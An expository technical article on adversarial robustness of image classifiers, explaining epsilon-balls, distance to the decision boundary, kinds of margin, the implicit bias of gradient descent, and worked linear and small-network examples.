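# The ε-ball around an input: why robust classification needs distance from the decision boundary

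## The ball, the decision boundary and the margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a label through many simple arithmetic steps, using numbers called weights that are learned from labelled examples. These networks label new photographs with high accuracy, but for most of them it is easy to find a change that is too faint for a person to notice and still changes the label. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at an input if no change below a stated size changes the label. Robustness at an input therefore depends on how far the input is from the nearest point where the label changes.

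Two groups discovered adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013, but similar attacks had already been shown against spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first of these to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) came from computer security and treated evasion as a search. Its algorithm starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and computes the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. It takes a small step that lowers the score, then repeats. If a step goes beyond a permitted distance from the original, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge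 of the permitted region. The method turned a handwritten "3" into an image that a classifier read as a "7", although it only weakly resembled one. It also got malicious PDF files past a linear malware detector almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see which characteristics of an image a deep network had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would flip the label and expected it to alter the background or the object's structure, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues also coined the term "adversarial example", as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable robustness.

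### Images as points

Biggio and colleagues stored each handwritten digit as 28 × 28 grey pixels and divided each pixel value by 255 so that it ran from 0 to 1. The resulting 784 numbers fix the image as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so it is a point with 3,072 coordinates.

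For each class k the network computes a score $z_k(x)$, often called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. This carves the space of images into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where the two highest scores tie. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, write the gap between class y and its closest rival as

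$$\phi_y(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

The classifier labels x as y exactly when $\phi_y(x)$ is positive, and the boundary of class y is the set of points where $\phi_y$ equals zero.

To speak of a small change one needs a way to measure it. Let δ be the list of amounts by which the pixel values change. Its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate:

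$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ε-ball around an image is the set of all points within distance ε of it. The ball is round under the ℓ2 norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε under the ℓ∞ norm, because ℓ∞ lets each coordinate change by up to ε independently of the others.

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by up to 8 steps on its original scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. These small changes add up over 3,072 coordinates. A corner of this cube, where every coordinate has moved by the full amount, is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, away from the image in ℓ2. Turning one pixel from black to white moves three coordinates by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are nearly the same size in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ the single-pixel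 change is about 32 times larger, so a radius can only be interpreted together with its norm.

### Robustness as distance

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use the standard definition, in which a classifier is ε-robust at x if it gives every point in the ε-ball around x the same label as x. The distance from x to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that this distance equals the largest ε at which the classifier is robust at x.

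Suppose that some point x′ in the ball gets a different label from x. The straight line from x to x′ stays inside the ball, because balls in both norms are convex. The gap $\phi_y$ is positive at x and zero or negative at x′, and since a network's scores vary continuously, it must be zero somewhere on that line. So the boundary passes through the ball. If instead the nearest label change is further than ε from x, the ball contains no label change. The classifier is therefore robust at x with radius ε exactly when the boundary is further than ε from x, except when the boundary is at exactly ε, where definitions differ on whether the ball includes its surface.

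For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for deep networks of realistic size, so researchers find upper and lower bounds. An attack that finds a label-changing point at distance 0.02 proves that the distance is at most 0.02. A proof that the label doesn't change within 0.01 shows that the distance is at least 0.01, and this lower bound is called a certified radius.

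### Distance, score margin and parameter-space margin

Papers in this field use the word "margin" for several different quantities, often without specifying which, a practice that *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes. One is the distance to the boundary just described, measured in units of pixel change. Another is the score margin, the gap $\phi_y(x)$, measured in units of the network's output.

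A large score margin does not imply a large distance from the decision boundary. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and a classifier answers "positive" when a score s(x) is above zero. If s(x) = 10x, the score at x = 1 is 10 and the boundary is at x = 0, a full unit away. Now suppose the score instead stays at −10 until x = 0.998, then climbs in a straight line to +10 at x = 1. The score at x = 1 is still 10, but the boundary is at x = 0.999, only 0.001 away, because the score climbs much more steeply. Inferring distance from the score margin requires a bound on how fast the score can change, called a Lipschitz constant, and ordinary training does not give networks a useful one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that networks misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, so in practice a large score margin does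 not show that an input is safe.

Score margin and distance to the decision boundary can still be correlated. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked CIFAR test images by each measure for a range of robustly trained networks and found rank correlations of up to 0.86. The two exceptions were networks trained with methods designed to increase the distance itself, one of them the method of Xu and colleagues. This suggests that the correlation in the other networks is partly a by-product of the usual ways of training for robustness.

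The parameter-space margin belongs to the theory of training. In many simple networks, doubling all the weights multiplies every score by a fixed factor and leaves the boundary where it was, so a raw score margin can grow without anything of interest happening. To remove this freedom, theorists measure the smallest score margin on the training set relative to the size of the weights. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, state the corresponding problem for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a network Φ with weights θ:

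$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example } (x_i, y_i).$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score margin of at least 1. Small weights limit how steep the score can be, which often keeps the decision boundary away from the data. But Smorodinsky and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in some settings, training approaches solutions to this problem whose boundaries are closer to the data than they need to be.

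### Stable predictions and correct ones

A classifier is robust at a point if its output stays the same throughout the ε-ball around that point, whether or not the output is correct. A program that answers "cat" to every image is robust everywhere, at any radius, but gets only one CIFAR-10 image in ten right. Brau and colleagues note that if the prediction at x is wrong, a certificate proves only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

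Stability and correctness also differ in a second way as ε grows. Evaluations assume that every point in the ball has the same true label as x. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on a different family of classifiers, explicitly states that an unchanged prediction amounts to robust accuracy only where the true label is also unchanged. The assumption is harmless for photographs at ε = 8/255, but it fails for a handwritten digit when the radius is large enough for the ball to include images that a person would read as another digit. A classifier that keeps its original label on those images is making a mistake.

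These definitions give three measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Brau and colleagues define it, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is ε-robust. When ε = 0, this equals clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and at which it has been proven ε-robust. Certified accuracy can never exceed the true robust accuracy, and it may be lower because the classifier may be robust at some images without a proof.

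The robust accuracy in published tables usually comes from attacks, and it can be too high because a weak attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. In the 2013 malware experiments, neural networks seemed to withstand the basic attack much better than the other classifiers did, because their score was almost flat over large regions and the gradient search stalled there. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the networks' apparent advantage shrank.

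Strong attacks give more dependable figures. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary for each of 10,000 test images and calculated the share that were correctly labelled and more than 8/255 from the boundary. By the equivalence above, that share should match the robust accuracy at 8/255, which they measured separately with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.48 for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images with 100 classes.

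Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. One network that Xu and colleagues used as a starting point had gone through only ordinary training, and it had 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### What standard training checks

Ordinary, or standard, training begins with a finite set of labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on them. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct class:

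$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{y_i}(x_i)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x_i)}}.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers L.

This formula depends on the scores only at the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and not at any other points, however close they are to a training image. Recall the two score functions from before, and let the training set be x = −1 with a negative label and x = +1 with a positive one. Both functions have the value −10 at the first point and +10 at the second, so their losses are identical. Yet the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point is 1 for one function and 0.001 for the other, and a steeper climb could make it arbitrarily small. Standard training can therefore produce a classifier with zero errors on the training set, and even a loss near zero, whose boundary is arbitrarily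 close to every training point.

Giving the right label throughout a ball around an example is harder than labeling the example alone. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) compares the network sizes needed for these two tasks, given N examples with d coordinates each. The radius can be at most half the class separation (the smallest distance between two examples with different labels), because beyond that, balls with different labels overlap and no classifier can be right on both. Let ρ be the radius as a fraction of this maximum. When ρ is below about 1/(5N√d), the number of weights that suffices for the points alone also suffices for the balls, up to logarithmic factors. For larger ρ, there are datasets for which the network's first layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. With CIFAR-10's dimensions and ρ = ½, that minimum is 768 units, while fitting the points alone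 imposes no such minimum. This is a worst case over datasets, and real photographs may well be easier.

The central claim is about what the loss requires and does not settle where the boundary ends up, because gradient descent does not pick at random among the weights that fit the data. For the training set used above, −1 and +1, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that once a network with two hidden units labels both points well enough, training moves its boundary towards the midpoint, the best place for it, though extremely slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* argues that, for networks in general, ordinary training does not account for the distance, so a method has to push the boundary away from the data explicitly. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) considers linear classifiers whose training points all lie in a flat subspace of the input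 space, and proves that minimizing cross-entropy by gradient descent can then give a smaller distance than the best one available. The fewer dimensions the subspace has, the more likely a poor result becomes.

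## A linear classifier and its two distances

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total, sign(w·x + b). Its decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0.

A change δ brings x onto this surface when it cancels the score, that is, when w·δ = −(w·x + b). To find the smallest such δ, one needs to know how much a change of a given size can move the score. The answer is the dual norm of w, the largest movement that a change of size 1 can produce:

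$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta.$$

A change of size ‖δ‖ moves the score by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖w‖∗, so it has to be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗ to reach the boundary. A change of exactly that size in the best direction does reach it, which gives

$$\text{distance}(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Under the ℓ2 norm, the best direction is along w, and the dual norm of w is its ordinary length. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate can move by the full amount at once, so the best change does this, moving each coordinate up or down according to the sign of its weight. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a similar closed form, for the nearest point on a plane in any norm, to place a boundary as close as possible to the points it misclassifies.

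The dual norm of the weight vector is also the Lipschitz constant of the linear score. A linear classifier's score margin therefore converts into a distance from the decision boundary, but the conversion factor depends on the norm used to measure it.

### An example with 10,001 coordinates

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y, and each of the other 10,000 coordinates equals 0.02y. The only two possible inputs are therefore v = (1, 0.02, …, 0.02) and −v.

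One way to classify them is with a single-coordinate classifier, which puts a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on all the others. The score is then +1 or −1, and the weight vector has norm 1 in every ℓp norm, so the distance to the boundary is 1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The proportional classifier uses every coordinate, with weights w = v. Its score at v is 1 + 10,000 × 0.02² = 5. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is √5, and their ℓ1 norm is 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 = 201. The ℓ2 distance from v to the decision boundary is therefore 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24, more than twice that of the single-coordinate classifier. But the ℓ∞ distance is 5/201, or about 0.025, which is less than the usual ball's radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.

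Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 100%. The two inputs are 2√5 apart in ℓ2 and 2 apart in ℓ∞, and in either norm no boundary can be more than half that distance from both inputs. The limit is therefore √5 in ℓ2, which the proportional classifier reaches, and 1 in ℓ∞, which the single-coordinate classifier reaches.

Lowering every coordinate of v by 8/255 makes the proportional classifier fail. The first coordinate drops only from 1 to 0.97, but each weak coordinate drops from 0.02 to about −0.011 and now counts towards the wrong class. The score falls by 201 × 8/255, or 6.3, from 5 to −1.3.

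Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each coordinate moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.07. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adding random noise to training images is a very inefficient defence because its expected effect on any linear score is zero. A network they trained on handwritten digits with this kind of noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

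### Where gradient descent ends up

For two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). In the example, y times x equals v for both inputs. With b = 0, every training example therefore has the same loss, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = -\frac{v}{1 + e^{\,w \cdot v}}.$$

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a positive multiple of v to the weights. The weights start at zero, so they are proportional to v after every step. The constant b stays at zero because the two labels are equally common and their contributions to its gradient cancel. Standard training produces the proportional classifier, with its ℓ∞ distance of 0.025, although the single-coordinate classifier also fits the data perfectly.

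This is a special case of a theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered any training set that some linear classifier without a constant term labels perfectly. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough step size and from any starting point, produces weights of the form

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

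where t counts the steps and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ gives the boundary with the maximum ℓ2 margin, meaning the greatest possible ℓ2 distance to the nearest training example. Since log t grows without limit and ρ(t) does not, the direction of the weights converges to that of ŵ.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary because the loss decays exponentially as scores grow. Once every example is on the correct side, the weights keep growing because larger scores always lower the loss. An example with score margin m then contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins soon outweigh the others. Gradient descent eventually adds only combinations of these nearest examples to the weights, and a separating direction built from the nearest examples alone defines the maximum-margin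 boundary.

Convergence is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the maximum margin closes like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. In the 10,001-coordinate example, suppose training starts from weights of length 1 at right angles to v, with a step size of 0.2. Gradient descent never removes this initial component, whose share of the weights shrinks only as the component along v grows. After a million steps the weights still point about 9 degrees away from v, and after a trillion steps between 4 and 5 degrees away. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a follow-up from 2018, proves a faster rate of log t/√t when each step is rescaled by the size of the gradient.

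Soudry and colleagues also looked for signs of this slow drift in a convolutional network (a standard type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10. By epoch 400, or 400 passes through the training set, the training error was already down to 0.07%. Between then and epoch 4,000, the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theorem predicts such a rise for linear classifiers, because growing weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, but the experiment only suggests that the same thing happens in the network.

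So the loss itself doesn't require any distance from the decision boundary, but gradient descent on separable data still favours linear classifiers with a large one. It does so slowly, and only for distance measured in the ℓ2 norm.

A support vector machine is a classifier trained explicitly to maximize the distance from its boundary to the nearest training examples. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) minimizes ‖w‖₂² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The nearest examples then have a score margin of exactly 1 and lie at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so minimizing the weight norm maximizes this distance. These examples are called "support vectors", and they alone determine the boundary. A quadratic programming solver can find it directly. For data that no flat boundary can separate, the paper's "soft margin" version lets examples violate the constraint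 but adds a penalty for each violation.

On the 10,001-coordinate example, a support vector machine gives w = v/5. This is the proportional classifier again, whose boundary is 0.025 from the input in ℓ∞, so maximizing the margin explicitly in the wrong norm helps no more than doing so implicitly. The remedy is to minimize the dual of the attack's norm. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) restate a result from robust optimization that among linear classifiers that separate the data, the most robust under a given norm has the smallest dual norm, subject to the support vector machine's constraints. Minimizing ‖w‖₁ in the example gives the single-coordinate classifier.

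Changing the optimizer can have the same effect as changing the objective. Faghri and colleagues combined this result with an earlier theorem about training on separable data with the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss. They concluded that gradient descent approaches the classifier most robust to ℓ2 changes, while coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, approaches the one most robust to ℓ∞ changes. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, gives the greatest robustness to ℓ1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Starting each method from zero on the example gives these distances:

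| Optimizer | Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | first coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | proportional to v | 5 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| Sign gradient descent | all equal | 201 | 2.01 | 0.020 |

Coordinate descent seems to provide ℓ∞ robustness without extra work, but *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) notes that it is computationally impractical for large models because it changes only one weight per step. Other common optimizers are not guaranteed to maximize the margin in either norm. When Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on a small two-dimensional dataset, it reached zero training error but had not converged to the maximum ℓ2 margin after two million epochs.

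### Training on the worst point in the ball

A more direct approach is to put the ball into the loss. Within the ε-ball around x, an attacker can lower the quantity y(w·x + b) by at most ε times the dual norm of w, and the best change achieves exactly that. Since the logistic loss falls as this quantity rises, its largest value over the ball is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)}\right) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\left[y(w \cdot x + b) \,-\, \varepsilon \|w\|_*\right]}\right).$$

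Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ version, with ε‖w‖₁ in the exponent. No such formula is available for deep networks, so training has to search each ball for a high-loss point instead.

In the example with ℓ∞ changes and b = 0, the quantity in square brackets splits into one term per coordinate:

$$w \cdot v - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \sum_j \left(v_j w_j - \varepsilon |w_j|\right).$$

At ε = 8/255, each unit of positive weight on the first coordinate adds 0.97 to the worst-case margin. A unit of positive weight on a weak coordinate adds 0.02, but the perturbation can subtract 0.031, so the worst-case margin falls by about 0.011. A unit of negative weight lowers it by 0.051. The best weight for all 10,000 weak coordinates is therefore zero, which leaves the single-coordinate classifier, whose boundary is at distance 1 from the input.

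Gradient descent approaches this solution unsteadily. With a step size of 1 and a start at zero, each weak weight rises to 0.010, falls to 0.0025, dips just below zero and then jumps to 0.014, while the first weight keeps growing. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that the direction still converges for any constant step size, as long as some linear classifier labels all the balls correctly. The limit is the direction with the maximum ℓ2 margin for the balls rather than for the points, and the gap to this limit shrinks like log log t/log t. They also proved that no fixed number of steps guarantees a small loss. For any number of steps T above a threshold that depends on the radius, they built a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on the radius. The dataset closely resembles the example here. It has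 a single input with one strong coordinate and a huge number of weak ones below the radius. The weights on the weak coordinates oscillate around zero and together outweigh the progress on the strong one.

The weak weights fall to zero only if the radius exceeds 0.02. At ε = 0.01, a positive weak weight still adds more to the margin than the perturbation can remove, and training approaches strong and weak weights in the ratio 0.99 to 0.01. The resulting ℓ∞ distance is 0.030, which is larger than 0.025 but still less than 8/255.

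The term ε‖w‖∗ looks like regularization, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence, but for a different attacker. Their loss is the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which support vector machines use, and their attacker has a total budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the data, then for every choice of w and b

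$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\ \sum_i \max\left(1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\right) = c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\left(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b),\, 0\right).$$

Minimizing the worst case on the left is therefore the same as training a support vector machine with a norm penalty. The proof relies on the fact that non-separable data always include a misclassified example. The hinge loss on that example rises in proportion to how far it is pushed in the wrong direction, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖∗, and no way of splitting the budget across examples raises it more.

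Both conditions matter for adversarial examples. The equality fails for the 10,001-coordinate data, which are separable. With w = v and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the attacker can lower a score only from 5 to about 3, so the hinge loss stays at zero, while the penalty on the right-hand side is 2.01. ε-ball robustness also lets the attacker move every input by up to ε, instead of sharing one budget among them. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor point out that with m examples this can require a penalty up to m times as large, and they consider separate budgets too pessimistic for ordinary noise. But an attacker can alter each image independently, so their theorem does not show that a regularized support vector machine is robust at any particular ε.

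Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference in terms of the loss. In worst-case training, the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the logistic function and stops mattering once the predictions are confident enough, whereas a penalty added outside keeps acting however confident they are. In the example, an outside ℓ1 penalty removes the weak weights however small its coefficient, while worst-case training removes them only when ε is above 0.02. When they trained a neural network on digits, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but with an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network unable to get below 5% training error.

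### The linear explanation and its limits

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples come from the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, not from their extreme non-linearity, which was the usual guess at the time. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ change of size ε, which changes no coordinate by more than ε, can move its score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of dimensions, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that modern networks inherit the problem because they consist mostly of parts that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train.

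"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports results for a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% once each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also uses its argument to derive an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as linear near the input and changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε again set to 0.25, one step of this attack caused a maxout network, a type of deep network, to misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images.

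In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described this account as generally accepted and set out to refute it. They objected that the score on the clean image also grows with the number of dimensions, so the ratio of the change in score to the score itself need not grow. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many dimensions, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both had a 2.7% error rate, and the image changes needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits looked equally strong to a person.

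They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half. A linear support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. By the distance formula, its boundary is about 0.5 away in ℓ∞, about 16 times the usual ε of 8/255, and an image moved to the boundary has a visibly grey right half. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, almost as many as in the example above, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to bring the boundary close.

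Each side is partly right about the 10,001-coordinate example. With n weak coordinates instead of 10,000, the ℓ∞ distance of the proportional classifier is (1 + 0.0004n)/(1 + 0.02n). This is 0.35 for n = 100, 0.067 for n = 1,000 and 0.025 for n = 10,000, but it never falls below 0.02. Extra dimensions reduce robustness as long as they shift the score from a strong coordinate to weak ones. Once the weak ones dominate the score, adding more changes almost nothing. Robustness then depends on how strongly each coordinate signals the label compared with ε, and enlarging an image of a digit doesn't change that strength.

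A linear classifier's robustness also depends on how it was trained. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisits the 3s and 7s and rejects the linear explanation, partly because penalties on the weights made a linear classifier much harder to fool. At about 4% clean error, the fast gradient sign method caused 64% errors with an ℓ2 penalty and 43% with an ℓ1 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty's advantage is consistent with the distance formula, since ℓ1 is the dual norm for ℓ∞ changes.

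Tanay and Griffin also noted that the changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a large image network look like faint static. They attributed the static to boundaries that tilt towards the data. Goodfellow and colleagues did not think deep networks had to share the weakness of linear ones. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training example and still give different examples different labels, but the score of a network with enough hidden units can.

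## Small neural networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent may not find a network whose score is flat around every training example, even if one exists. The training of large image classifiers is too complicated to prove whether it does, but researchers have worked out where the decision boundary goes for very small networks, and for somewhat larger ones trained on very regular data.

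### Two hidden units and two training points

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied what is close to the smallest non-linear case. They used the earlier pair of training examples, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1, for which the best threshold is 0. Their network is

$$\Phi(x) = [w_1 x + b_1]_+ - [w_2 x + b_2]_+,$$

where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is a common source of non-linearity in neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the two weights and the two constants, or biases, to lower the exponential loss

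$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{\Phi(-1)} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-\Phi(1)}.$$

Once the loss is below 0.5, the network labels both examples correctly. After some further training the first unit responds only to the example at +1 and the second only to the example at −1. Between the examples there is a stretch where both units are active, and the boundary is the point where they cancel:

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

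The score margins at the two examples are now m₁ = w₁ + b₁ and m₂ = b₂ − w₂. A gradient step of size η adds the same amount, ½ηe^(−m₁), to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant while m₁ grows by ηe^(−m₁). In the second unit the step lowers w₂ and raises b₂ by equal amounts, so w₂ + b₂ stays constant while m₂ grows by ηe^(−m₂). The smaller margin always grows faster, so the two converge, and both end up growing like ln t, where t is the number of steps. Rewriting the numerator and denominator of x* in these terms gives

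$$b_2 - b_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 - b_1) + (w_2 + b_2)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_2 - m_1),$$

$$w_1 - w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 - b_1) - (w_2 + b_2)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 + m_2).$$

The terms in square brackets are constant, so the numerator converges to a fixed value. The denominator grows like ln t, so x* approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t unless the numerator's limit is exactly zero. A random starting point has probability zero of producing that limit.

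As with linear classifiers, halving the remaining distance therefore takes roughly the square of the number of steps taken so far. Suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.3, zero biases and a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0, and gradient descent moves it to about 0.20 after some 600 steps, then back to 0.10 after a million steps and 0.048 after a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a lower bound on x* for starting values in this range that also shrinks only like 1/ln t.

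They also ran 10,000 simulations from a standard random initialization, with zero biases and a step size of 0.05. Only 2,368 runs reached a small loss, because w₁ has to start positive and w₂ negative. In all of these, the numerator settled at half the difference between the starting sizes of the two weights, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. This limit was more than 1 in about 10% of the successful runs. In those runs, the denominator has to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the midpoint, which takes on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

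Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is fair if the goal is to reach the optimum. But in the example above, the boundary is never closer than about 0.80 to a training point, and the maximum possible distance is 1, so the slow convergence reduces robustness only a little. They also think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of a large network, but this is a plausibility argument and they don't prove it. For linear classifiers, they cite methods that close the gap at the rate 1/t, or exponentially fast, by rescaling the steps or the weights. They warn that in a non-linear network such large steps may overshoot and switch a ReLU off permanently.

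### What gradient descent maximizes

In the two-point case the boundary at least heads for the right place. A more general theorem describes where training heads in larger networks, but its subject is the parameter-space margin and not the distance to the boundary. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, considered networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers, and so do two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the hidden layer. For a network Φ with weights θ, the parameter-space margin is

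$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}}.$$

Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough for every training example to be classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. They also proved that the weights approach directions that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin. These are first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints, and a point can satisfy them without being even a local optimum. For ReLU networks, the theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

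Lyu and Li also trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. The parameter-space margin rose slowly to about 0.00018 with a fixed step size and reached about 0.0012 with a step size that grew as the loss fell. Longer training also noticeably increased the ℓ2 distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary.

The parameter-space margin and the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary can therefore rise together. However, the proven result is only a lower bound: the distance is at least the margin divided by a suitable Lipschitz constant. The true distance may be much larger than this bound, by a factor that differs between networks, so a network with a larger parameter-space margin than another can still have a decision boundary much closer to the data.

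### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training can favour the less robust network for this reason. Their training examples have d coordinates and lie on a sphere of radius √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The inner product of any two examples is at most c·d in absolute value, for some c below 1. If c is small, the examples are nearly at right angles.

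A robust two-layer network for such data is easy to write down. It has one hidden unit per training example:

$$N(x) = \sum_j y_j\,[w_j \cdot x + b_j]_+, \qquad w_j = \frac{2x_j}{(1-c)\,d}, \qquad b_j = -\frac{1+c}{1-c}.$$

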